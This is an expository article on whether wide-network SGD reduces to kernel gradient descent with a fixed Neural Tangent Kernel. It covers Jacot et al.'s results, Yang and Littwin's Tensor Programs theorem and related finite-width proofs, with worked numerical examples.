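# Does SGD training of wide neural networks reduce to kernel gradient descent with a fixed Neural Tangent Kernel, and for which architectures?

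## What is the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It gives approximately how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and proved that in very wide networks the kernel barely depends on the random initial parameters and barely changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes kernel gradient descent, a much simpler procedure with a well-understood theory. Their proof covered fully connected networks under an idealised, continuous form of training. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, extended the result to stochastic gradient descent and a very large class of architectures.

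### Networks, losses and training steps

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$. Here $x$ is the input, say the pixel values of an image, and $w$ is a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. To keep the notation light, take the output to be a single number. A small example has one hidden layer:

$$f(x; w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $n$ hidden units computes a weighted sum $u_i \cdot x$ of the input and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to it, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$. The linear readout layer then adds up the results with weights $v_i$. The parameters are all the $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the width is $n$. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the width is the number of channels in a layer. Deeper networks feed the output of one hidden layer into the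 next.

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label $y$. The squared loss is $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$. What matters below is the loss derivative $\chi$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which for the squared loss is just the error $f - y$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one training example $x_t$ at a time and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. By the chain rule the update is

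$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\chi_t\,\nabla_w f(x_t; w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla_w f$ is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The loss enters only through the single number $\chi_t$. Practical SGD averages over a small batch of examples at each step. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set every time, and gradient flow is what full-batch descent turns into when the steps become infinitely small and the parameters move continuously.

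### How the kernel appears

The update describes what happens to the parameters, but a user of the network cares about its outputs. If the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the output at any input $x$:

$$f(x; w+\delta) - f(x; w) \approx \nabla_w f(x; w)\cdot \delta.$$

Now put the SGD step in place of $\delta$. Writing $f_t(x)$ for $f(x; w_t)$,

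$$f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K_t(x, x_t), \qquad K_t(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_t)\cdot\nabla_w f(x'; w_t).$$

SGD moves the parameters along the gradient at $x_t$, and the gradient at $x$ converts that movement into a change in the output. The inner product of these two gradients, $K_t$, is called the empirical kernel. The term "empirical" comes from *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) and means that at finite width the kernel depends on the network's particular weights.

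A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that behaves like a similarity measure. It is the inner product of two feature vectors, one for each input. For the empirical kernel, the features are the parameter gradients. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an entry is large when two inputs induce similar gradients, so a step that changes the prediction on one tends to change the prediction on the other in a related direction.

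Kernel gradient descent applies the update above exactly, with a fixed kernel $K$. A step on $x_t$ changes the output at every $x$ by $-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t)$, which can be computed without tracking any parameters. For example, take two training inputs with $K(x_1,x_1)=K(x_2,x_2)=1$ and $K(x_1,x_2)=0.5$. Their labels are 2 and 0, both outputs start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on $x_1$, where the loss derivative is $-2$, raises the output at $x_1$ by 0.2 and the output at $x_2$ by 0.1, although the output at $x_2$ was already correct. A step on $x_2$ then lowers the output at $x_2$ to 0.09 and the output at $x_1$ to 0.195.

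Jacot and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to move the analysis of training from a network's parameters to its outputs. This is most of the kernel's appeal, because the squared loss is convex in the outputs but usually not in the parameters.

The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give three reasons why the empirical kernel of a real network looks hopeless to work with: it is a sum over every parameter, it changes as the parameters change, and it depends on the random initial weights. The Taylor expansion is also only approximate. If $f$ were linear in its parameters, the gradients would never change, so the kernel would stay fixed and the expansion would be exact. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but Jacot and colleagues showed that very wide ones train as if they were.

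### Why the scaling factor is there

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ in the example belongs to what the literature calls the NTK parametrisation. Every weight is a trainable number, drawn at the start from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), times a fixed factor of one over the square root of the layer's input size. The readout layer of the example has $n$ inputs, hence $1/\sqrt n$. (Strictly, the hidden layer should carry a factor for the input dimension too. That dimension does not grow, so the example leaves it out.)

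One purpose of the $1/\sqrt n$ factor is to keep the output from growing with $n$. A sum of $n$ independent random terms has variance proportional to $n$, so dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ makes its variance constant.

Ordinary practice omits the $1/\sqrt n$ factor and instead draws the weights with variance $1/n$. The two networks have identical statistics at the start and can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ. In the NTK parametrisation, the derivative of the output with respect to $v_i$ is $\phi(u_i\cdot x)/\sqrt n$, so the sum of the $n$ squared derivatives stays roughly constant as $n$ grows. Without the factor, each derivative is $\phi(u_i\cdot x)$, so the sum and the kernel grow like $n$, and the learning rate must shrink to compensate. Lee and colleagues note that the NTK parametrisation normalises the backward pass as well as the forward one, and that the two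 versions train identically once the learning rate of each weight matrix absorbs a width-dependent factor. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 and compared the behaviour to that of a conventional network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates with width lead to quite different limits.

### The random function at the start

Before training, the one-hidden-layer network is a sum of $n$ independent random terms with mean zero, divided by $\sqrt n$. By the central limit theorem, its output at any one input tends to a normal distribution as $n$ grows. In this limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, which makes the network a Gaussian process. Its covariance, which measures how strongly the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ vary together, is the average of $\phi(u\cdot x)\,\phi(u\cdot x')$ over the random draw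 of $u$.

Radford Neal proved in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews et al., 2018) extended the result to deep networks. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) gave a new proof for fully connected networks whose depth and input and output dimensions stay fixed while the hidden widths go to infinity.

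The network's output at initialization therefore stays random however wide the network is. Two infinitely wide networks with different random initial weights compute different functions but have the same kernel.

### Two separate claims

Jacot and colleagues proved two things about the kernel, which people often run together. Yang and Littwin gave them the names NTKInit and NTKTrain.

NTKInit concerns the moment before training. As the width goes to infinity, the empirical kernel at random initialisation converges to a deterministic limit, the infinite-width NTK, written $\mathring K$ below. In the one-hidden-layer example the reason is visible on the page. Differentiating with respect to all the weights gives

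$$K_0(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\phi(u_i\cdot x)\,\phi(u_i\cdot x') + (x\cdot x')\,v_i^2\,\phi'(u_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(u_i\cdot x')\Big],$$

where the first product comes from the readout weights and the second from the hidden ones. This is an average of $n$ independent copies of the same random quantity, so by the law of large numbers it settles on the expected value. For ReLU and two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the expected value is

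$$\mathring K(x,x') = \frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and about 0.5 when the angle between them is 57.5 degrees. These are the values used in the two-input calculation above.

Deeper networks need a recursion. Write $\Sigma^{(L)}$ for the covariance of the Gaussian process that a network with $L$ layers of weights tends to, and $\dot\Sigma^{(L)}$ for the same average with $\phi'$ in place of $\phi$. Then

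$$\mathring K^{(L+1)}(x,x') = \mathring K^{(L)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x').$$

The last term is the contribution of the final layer, and the product is the contribution of all the layers below it. The limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights.

NTKTrain is the stronger claim that, in the same limit, the kernel stays at $\mathring K$ throughout training, up to any fixed time over which the accumulated loss derivative stays bounded. The averaging argument for NTKInit doesn't imply this, because after one update the weights are no longer independent draws. The assumptions are also stronger. Jacot and colleagues worked with gradient flow and sent the layer widths to infinity one after another, not together. They also required $\phi$ to have a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU because of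 its corner, although they remarked that the smoothness did not seem strictly necessary and used ReLU in their own experiments.

One of those experiments illustrates both claims by plotting the kernel of depth-4 networks before training and after 200 steps of gradient descent, for ten random initialisations at each of two widths, 500 and 10,000. At width 500, the kernel differed visibly between initialisations (a failure of NTKInit at finite width) and grew during training (a failure of NTKTrain). At width 10,000, the kernel varied less between initialisations and barely changed during training.

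If the kernel stays fixed during training, changes inside the network cannot influence how it learns, and the hidden layers keep essentially the features they had at random initialisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as the theory's main conceptual limit, since practical networks reorganise their internal representations.

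### Solving the squared loss

With a fixed kernel and the squared loss, training has an exact solution. Stack the outputs on the $N$ training inputs into a vector $f_t$ and the labels into a vector $y$, and let $\mathring K$ now stand for the $N\times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Under gradient flow on the summed loss,

$$\frac{d f_t}{dt} = -\eta\,\mathring K\,(f_t - y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_t - y = e^{-\eta \mathring K t}\,(f_0 - y).$$

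The exponential of a matrix is easiest to understand through the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it scales without rotating. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, independently of the error along the other eigenvectors.

Take the two training inputs from before, with labels 2 and 0, both outputs starting at 0, and $\eta = 1$. The kernel matrix is

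$$\mathring K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.5. An error shared by both examples halves every 0.46 units of time, while an error in the difference between them takes three times as long, 1.39 units. The initial error $(-2, 0)$ is an equal mixture of the two, $-(1,1)-(1,-1)$, and so

$$f_t(x_1) = 2 - e^{-1.5t} - e^{-0.5t}, \qquad f_t(x_2) = e^{-0.5t} - e^{-1.5t}.$$

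| Time | Output at $x_1$ (label 2) | Output at $x_2$ (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The output at $x_2$ starts out correct, rises to about 0.38 because the inputs are similar under the kernel, and then slowly returns as the error along the slow direction decays. Full-batch descent with finite steps behaves much the same way, with $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ in place of $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. It converges here only if $\eta$ is below $4/3$, since otherwise each step overshoots along the fast direction and leaves an error there at least as large as before.

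In real data the eigenvalues can be much further apart. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108, about forty times smaller. (Their loss averages over the data points, so their eigenvalues include a factor of $1/N$ that the ones above do not.) They saw this as a reason for stopping training early, because the directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier.

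A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues because its entries are inner products. If it also has full rank, all its eigenvalues are positive, so every factor $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ goes to zero and the outputs converge to the labels, whatever the labels are. Without full rank, this can fail. For example, if two training inputs have identical gradients of length 1, all four entries of their kernel matrix are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Because of the zero eigenvalue, the difference between the two outputs never changes. If the outputs start equal and the labels are 2 and 0, both outputs converge to 1. Jacot and colleagues proved that the infinite-width NTK matrix has full rank for distinct inputs of length 1, provided the network has at least one hidden layer and $\phi$ is not a polynomial.

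A perfect fit to the training data does not settle what the network predicts elsewhere. The same equation does that too. At a new input $x$ the trained output is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \mathring K(x, X)\,\mathring K^{-1}(y - f_0(X)),$$

where $X$ stands for the list of training inputs. Averaged over initialisations, this is kernel regression, an old statistical method in which the user normally picks the kernel by hand. In the two-input example it comes to $\tfrac83 \mathring K(x,x_1) - \tfrac43 \mathring K(x,x_2)$ when the network starts at zero everywhere. For other losses, such as the cross-entropy common in classification, the outputs still follow the kernel equation with the loss derivative in place of $f_t - y$. The equation is then no longer linear, and in general it has no closed-form solution.

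## What exactly has been proved about SGD?

Jacot and colleagues analysed gradient flow in fully connected networks, but practical training takes steps of finite size, usually on a few examples at a time, and uses many other architectures as well. Yang and Littwin's main result, Theorem 5.3, covers ordinary SGD on any network that a Tensor Program can represent. A Tensor Program is a computation that combines random matrices and vectors through matrix multiplication, coordinatewise functions and averages over coordinates.

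### The theorem

Take a randomly initialised network of width $n$ in the NTK parametrisation. Suppose that a Tensor Program represents the network, and that the derivatives of the program's coordinatewise functions grow no faster than a polynomial. Train the network by SGD with batch size 1 and learning rate 1. At step $t$ the training input is $x_t$, and $\mathcal L_t$ is the loss as a function of the output, with the label already filled in. Suppose finally that each $\mathcal L_t$ is continuous (the proof in fact uses a continuous derivative). Then, for every input $x$ and every step $t$, the output $f_t(x)$ converges almost surely to a random variable $\mathring f_t(x)$ as $n\to\infty$, and these limits satisfy

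$$\mathring f_{t+1}(x) - \mathring f_t(x) = -\mathring K(x,x_t)\,\mathcal L_t'\big(\mathring f_t(x_t)\big).$$

This is kernel gradient descent with the infinite-width NTK. Adding up the first $T$ steps, and writing $\mathring\chi_t$ for the loss derivative $\mathcal L_t'(\mathring f_t(x_t))$, gives

$$\mathring f_T(x) = \mathring f_0(x) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathring\chi_t\,\mathring K(x,x_t).$$

So the trained network is its initial function plus one kernel term for each training step.

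Yang and Littwin extend the result from batch size 1 to any fixed batch size, and to networks with several outputs. They say this requires only extra notation. When the network processes each example separately, as is usual, the right-hand side becomes an average over the batch.

A learning rate of 1 is no real restriction either. A step of size $\eta$ on the loss $\mathcal L$ is identical to a step of size 1 on the loss $\eta\mathcal L$, and the theorem allows a different loss at every step. It therefore covers any schedule of learning rates that is chosen in advance and does not depend on the width.

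The architecture (including its depth), the data and the number of steps also stay fixed as $n$ grows. Hidden layers may have different widths if the ratios between them stay fixed. The theorem doesn't cover limits in which the depth or the training time grows with the width, and the answer there could be different. The fixed data include the sequence of training inputs. If the order is random but doesn't depend on the weights, the theorem applies to each possible order.

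### Why the limit is still random

An infinitely wide network starts as a draw from a Gaussian process, so $\mathring f_0(x)$ and every later $\mathring f_t(x)$ are random. The recursion adds no further randomness, so the initial outputs and the order of the examples determine all the later outputs.

The phrase "almost surely" therefore needs some care. It means that if one draws the networks of all widths together, their outputs converge with probability 1. The natural way to draw them together is to keep the old units and add new ones, but then the initial output does not converge. In the one-hidden-layer example, it is a sum of $n$ independent terms divided by $\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the width halves the contribution of the old terms and adds new randomness of the same order as the original output, no matter how large $n$ already is.

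Yang and Littwin avoid this problem by conditioning on the values of the initial outputs at the finitely many inputs of interest. Given these values, every later output converges almost surely to the number that the recursion produces. The conditioning constrains the readout weights in only a fixed number of the $n$ directions, so its effect on the rest of the calculation vanishes as $n$ grows.

### Two steps by hand

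Suppose two training inputs have the same kernel values as before, $\mathring K(x_1,x_1)=\mathring K(x_2,x_2)=1$ and $\mathring K(x_1,x_2)=0.5$. The subscripts here number the inputs, not the steps. The loss is the squared loss, whose derivative is the output minus the label. The labels are 1 and $-1$, the learning rate is 0.5, and both outputs happen to start at 0.

The first SGD step uses $x_1$. The loss derivative is $0-1=-1$, so the output at $x_1$ rises by $0.5\times1\times1=0.5$ and the output at $x_2$ rises by $0.5\times1\times0.5=0.25$. The output at $x_2$ moves in the wrong direction, since its label is $-1$. The second step uses $x_2$, where the loss derivative is $0.25-(-1)=1.25$, so the output at $x_2$ falls by 0.625 to $-0.375$, and the output at $x_1$ falls by 0.3125 to 0.1875.

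The same arithmetic works for the opposite order, and for a single full-batch step on the summed loss:

| Training so far | Output at $x_1$ (label 1) | Output at $x_2$ (label $-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.1875 | $-0.375$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.375 | $-0.1875$ |
| Both at once | 0.25 | $-0.25$ |

The order matters because the loss derivative at the second step depends on how the first step changed the output. In this case the network ends up closer to the label of whichever example came last. This effect persists at infinite width, where SGD becomes stochastic kernel descent that visits the examples in the same order as the original training run, not full-batch descent or gradient flow.

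In this example, the order of the inputs affects the learned function if training stops early, but the effect fades with enough training. If SGD keeps alternating between the two inputs, the errors eventually shrink by about 29% per pass, whichever input goes first, and the outputs converge to the labels. The final function is the same for both orders at every input, not just at $x_1$ and $x_2$. It differs from the initial function by $c_1\mathring K(x,x_1)+c_2\mathring K(x,x_2)$ for some coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, and fitting the two labels determines these coefficients because the kernel matrix is invertible.

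The recursion also gives the output at inputs outside the training set. Suppose a third input has kernel value 0.8 with $x_1$ and 0.2 with $x_2$, and its output also starts at 0. The step on $x_1$ raises this output by 0.4, and the step on $x_2$ lowers it by $0.5\times1.25\times0.2=0.125$, so the output is now 0.275.

Starting at zero was a choice made for easy arithmetic. If the initial outputs at $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $a$ and $b$, training on $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives

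$$0.1875+0.5625a-0.25b \quad\text{and}\quad -0.375-0.125a+0.5b.$$

Across random initialisations, $a$ and $b$ are jointly normal, so the outputs after two steps are jointly normal, with means 0.1875 and $-0.375$. With the squared loss, the outputs are jointly normal after any number of steps, because the loss's derivative is linear in the output. With the cross-entropy loss, the limit is still random but generally not normal.

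### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.3 guarantees that the gap between the network and the kernel recursion closes as $n$ grows, but it gives no rate. The theorem would hold whether the gap shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ or like $1/\log n$. Yang and Littwin note that the depth, the data and the training time affect the speed of convergence, but they are concerned only with whether convergence happens.

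The convergence also holds separately at each step, not uniformly over all steps. At step 100, the output is very likely within 0.01 of its limit once the network is wide enough, but the width needed at step 1,000,000 may be far larger. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single width works for every step, so it can't by itself describe a network of fixed width trained until the loss stops falling.

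Training that follows the kernel does not necessarily reduce the loss. If the learning rate is large enough to make the kernel recursion diverge, the theorem still applies, and a wide enough network diverges too. Even with a small learning rate, the loss can level off above zero if the kernel matrix lacks full rank.

The theorem does not guarantee good predictions on new inputs, because it places no condition on the labels. If the labels were random coin flips, a wide network would follow the kernel just as closely, but no training method could make its predictions on new examples better than chance.

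### Earlier proofs

Jacot and colleagues sent the layer widths to infinity one after another because this makes the proofs much simpler. The proofs use induction on depth, and at each layer, the layers below are already infinitely wide and can be replaced by their limit. They thought the results could in principle be strengthened to let all the widths grow together.

The sequential limit isn't meaningful for some architectures. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same $n\times n$ weight matrix at each step. Unrolled, it looks like a deep network with one layer per item, but all those layers share a matrix and therefore a width, so the first layer can't be made infinitely wide while the second is still finite. Yang and Littwin avoid the problem by sending a single $n$ to infinity throughout the network at once.

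Other researchers worked at finite width from the start. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer and the squared loss. They used full-batch gradient descent, and in their main analysis they trained only the hidden weights. Their proof runs in a circle, in a good way:

- While the hidden weights stay near their starting values, few ReLU units switch on or off for any training input, so the kernel matrix stays close to where it began.
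- While the kernel matrix stays close to where it began, its smallest eigenvalue stays safely above zero, so the training error shrinks exponentially.
- Because the error shrinks exponentially, the total push on each weight is small, and the weights stay near their starting values.

Du and colleagues conclude that the kernel matrix of a network of width $n$ changes by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ however long training runs, whereas Jacot and colleagues' result covered only finite training time. For gradient flow, Du and colleagues' theorem requires a very large width, of order $N^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest limiting eigenvalue and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. With a hundred examples, $N^6$ alone is a trillion. They used only the simplest probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce the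 required width.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that SGD itself converges on deep ReLU networks of finite width. If the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two training inputs, then with high probability SGD brings the squared loss below any target $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is unusually fast for SGD, which usually slows down near a solution because the gradients from different examples still point in different directions. Here one set of parameters fits every example, so all the gradients shrink to zero together.

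Allen-Zhu and colleagues also bounded how far the kernel moves during training. Trained weights are no longer independent random draws, so they showed that the kernel stays nearly constant for all weights within a small distance of the starting weights, and that SGD never leaves this region. They extended their convergence results to convolutional and residual networks, but acknowledged that the polynomials in their bounds are large and might not apply directly in practice.

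*Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion for binary classification with a broad family of losses. The paper bounds how far the weights move, not how far the kernel moves. Its condition on the data is milder because it only requires inputs with different labels to be some distance apart.

For the networks they cover, these theorems are in some ways stronger than Theorem 5.3, since they hold at finite width and guarantee a low training loss. Their main conclusions concern that loss, while Yang and Littwin obtain the limiting output at every input after every step. The 2018 method is also hard to extend to new architectures, because each one needs its own estimates. Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the proof in their separate paper on recurrent networks at 80 pages, compared with 30 for the feedforward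 case. A recurrent network reuses the same matrix throughout, so a layer-by-layer argument can't rely on fresh random weights at each layer, as it can in a feedforward network.

*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) had already covered all the standard architectures, but only for NTKInit. It proved that the kernel at initialisation converges almost surely for any combination of fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers with skip connections, pooling, normalisation and attention, and it gave a procedure for computing the limit. The mathematics applied only to computations that resemble the first backward pass through an untrained network. From the second step on, the weights contain gradients that depend on the initial weights, and handling those took a more expressive version of the Tensor Programs language and a more general theorem about the limits of its programs.

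## Why does the kernel stay fixed?

Each SGD step changes the output of a wide network by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, yet the empirical kernel, which depends on the same weights, stays almost fixed. This is possible because each step consists of a huge number of tiny changes, which add up in the output but barely affect an average such as the kernel. Yang and Littwin work through two small networks before the general proof. The law of large numbers is nearly enough for the first. The second takes more care because it contains a random matrix that acts in both the forward and backward passes.

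### One hidden layer

The one-hidden-layer network from before outputs the sum of $v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x)$ divided by $\sqrt n$. We freeze the readout weights $v_i$ and train only the hidden weights $u_i$. The hidden value of unit $i$ is $h_i(x)=u_i\cdot x$.

The derivative of $f(x_t)$ with respect to $u_i$ is $v_i\,\phi'(h_i(x_t))\,x_t/\sqrt n$. An SGD step on $x_t$ with learning rate 1 moves $u_i$ by $-\chi_t$ times this derivative, so the hidden value at any input $x$ moves by

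$$\Delta h_i(x) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\chi_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\,\phi'(h_i(x_t))\,v_i.$$

The right side depends on the width only through the factor $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 hidden units, each hidden value is of order 1 and changes by roughly 0.01.

To get the change in the output, multiply each move by the slope $\phi'(h_i(x))$ and by the readout factor $v_i/\sqrt n$, then add up:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\chi_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^2\,\phi'(h_i(x))\,\phi'(h_i(x_t)).$$

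The readout weight now appears squared. One factor of $v_i$ comes from backpropagating the gradient through the readout to unit $i$, and the other comes from the forward pass. Suppose two units have the same hidden weights but opposite readout weights. SGD moves their hidden values in opposite directions, and both moves change the output in the same direction. The $n$ contributions are each of order $1/n$, so together they change the output by order 1. If the moves were independent of the readout weights, the contributions would have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of order $1/\sqrt n$.

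At the first step, the law of large numbers applies to this average over hidden units, as it did to the kernel at initialisation. Since $v_i$ has variance 1 and is independent of the hidden values, the limit is

$$\Delta f(x) \to -\chi_t\,(x_t\cdot x)\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(h(x))\,\phi'(h(x_t))\big],$$

where $h(x)$ and $h(x_t)$ are the hidden values of a single random unit. Everything after $-\chi_t$ is the infinite-width NTK of this network, without the readout's term because the readout is frozen.

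(Multiplying by the slope ignores the curvature of $\phi$. For a smooth $\phi$ the resulting error in each unit is of order $1/n$, the square of the move. There are $n$ such errors, each with a readout factor of order $1/\sqrt n$, so they change the output by at most order $1/\sqrt n$.)

### Numbers for a sine activation

The expectation has a simple closed form when $\phi$ is the sine function, whose derivative is the cosine. Take two inputs of length 1 with inner product 0.5. Their hidden values at a random unit are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. To find the expected product of their cosines, rewrite the product as half the cosine of the difference plus half the cosine of the sum. The difference has variance 1, the sum has variance 3, and the expected cosine of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ is $e^{-s^2/2}$. Therefore

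$$\mathbb E[\cos h(x)\cos h(x')] = \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.5}+e^{-1.5}\big) = e^{-1}\cosh(0.5)\approx 0.415.$$

Multiplying by the inner product of the inputs gives a kernel value of about 0.207 for the pair. For an input paired with itself, the correlation is 1 and the kernel is $e^{-1}\cosh(1)\approx0.568$.

We now train the network on one of these inputs with the squared loss, a label of 1 and an initial output of 0, so the loss derivative is $-1$. In the infinite-width limit, one step raises the output by 0.568 at that input and by 0.207 at the other. The table shows results at the training input for three finite widths. The ± figures are standard deviations over random initialisations, and the last column shows the typical change if the units' contributions had random signs.

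| Width | Typical move of a hidden value | Rise in the output | Change with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 0.57 ± 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00075 | 0.568 ± 0.001 | 0.0012 |

If the readout weights train too, the kernel regains its readout term, the average of $\phi(h_i(x))\,\phi(h_i(x_t))$. For the sine, this term is 0.192 between the two inputs and 0.432 between an input and itself, which brings the full kernel to 0.399 and exactly 1, respectively. The changes in the readout weights also multiply the changes in the hidden values, but both changes are small, so this cross term adds only order $1/\sqrt n$ to the output.

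### After more than one step

From the second step on, the hidden weights depend on the readout weights, because every earlier move was proportional to $v_i$. In this network, that dependence does not affect the infinite-width limit. After $T$ steps, a hidden value equals its initial value plus $T$ moves of order $1/\sqrt n$ each, and for any fixed $T$ their total goes to zero as the width grows. The distribution of hidden values across the layer therefore tends to the distribution at initialisation, and its dependence on the readout weights vanishes. The units affect one another only through the loss derivative, a single shared number. So the average in the formula for $\Delta f$ has the same limit at every step, and only the loss derivative changes.

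The kernel and the output respond so differently because the kernel is a plain average of $n$ terms. If each term moves by order $1/\sqrt n$, then the average moves by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, even if all the terms move in the same direction. The output is a sum of $n$ terms divided by $\sqrt n$, not by $n$, so moves of the same size can shift it by order 1 when they line up. (In other parametrisations the hidden values themselves can move by order 1, and then this argument fails.)

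The hidden layer as a whole does change. In the sine example, the changes in the $n$ hidden values at the training input form a vector whose length tends to about 0.75 as the width grows. The vector of hidden values itself has length about $\sqrt n$, so the relative change vanishes. Jacot and colleagues remarked that although individual activations change less as the width grows, their collective change stays significant, and this is how the lower layers learn. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) uses the change in a layer's norm to argue that one can study learned features even in an infinite-width limit. However, its setting differs from Yang and Littwin's because the last hidden layer stays at a finite width while the others grow.

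### Adding a second hidden layer

Yang and Littwin's second network has an $n\times n$ matrix $W$ between its two hidden layers. Its entries are $W_{ij}=w_{ij}/\sqrt n$, where each $w_{ij}$ is trainable and initialized as a standard normal. The first-layer hidden values are $g_j(x)=u_j\cdot x$, with activations $z_j=\phi(g_j)$, and the second-layer hidden values are $h=Wz$. The output is again the sum of $v_i\,\phi(h_i)$ divided by $\sqrt n$, and the readout weights $v_i$ are not trained.

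Let $b_i(x)=v_i\,\phi'(h_i(x))$, which is $\sqrt n$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $h_i$. Backpropagation produces the vector $b$ at the second layer, then multiplies it by $W^\top$ to get the gradient at the first layer.

A training step changes $h$ in two ways. The first is through $W$ itself. Each $w_{ij}$ moves by $-\chi_t\,b_i(x_t)\,z_j(x_t)/n$, which is even less than a first-layer weight moves. But $h_i$ adds up $n$ of these moves, each multiplied by $z_j(x)/\sqrt n$, so this part of its change is

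$$-\frac{\chi_t}{\sqrt n}\; b_i(x_t)\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n z_j(x_t)\,z_j(x).$$

This is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as in the smaller network. As before, the readout weight in $b_i$ multiplies the readout weight in the output, and by the law of large numbers the middle matrix contributes $\mathbb E[z(x)z(x_t)]\,\mathbb E[\phi'(h(x))\phi'(h(x_t))]$ to the kernel.

The second way is through the first layer, where the gradient includes the factor $W^\top b(x_t)$. The step changes $z_j(x)$ by

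$$-\frac{\chi_t}{\sqrt n}\,(x_t\cdot x)\,D_j\,\big(W^\top b(x_t)\big)_j, \qquad D_j=\phi'(g_j(x))\,\phi'(g_j(x_t)).$$

In the next forward pass, the network multiplies this change by $W$. With $D$ written as a diagonal matrix, the second layer receives a multiple of $W D W^\top b(x_t)$. The same random matrix appears twice, as $W^\top$ from the backward pass and as $W$ from the forward pass, so the usual argument for averages of independent terms no longer applies directly.

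### A matrix times its own transpose

The simplest version of the problem leaves out $D$ and replaces $b$ with a vector $a$ that doesn't depend on $W$. Coordinate $i$ of $WW^\top a$ is

$$(WW^\top a)_i = a_i\sum_{j=1}^n W_{ij}^2 \;+\; \sum_{k\neq i} a_k\sum_{j=1}^n W_{ij}W_{kj}.$$

The entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$, so the sum of squares in the first term converges to 1 and the term itself converges to $a_i$. The second term is a sum of many uncorrelated pieces with mean zero, so by a central limit argument it tends to a normal variable whose variance is the average of the squared coordinates of $a$. So $WW^\top a$ is approximately $a$ plus independent Gaussian noise.

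If every coordinate of $a$ is 1, for example, the coordinates of $WW^\top a$ look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If $W^\top$ is replaced with an independent random matrix of the same kind, the coordinates still have variance 1, but their mean drops to 0 because the product no longer contains a copy of $a$.

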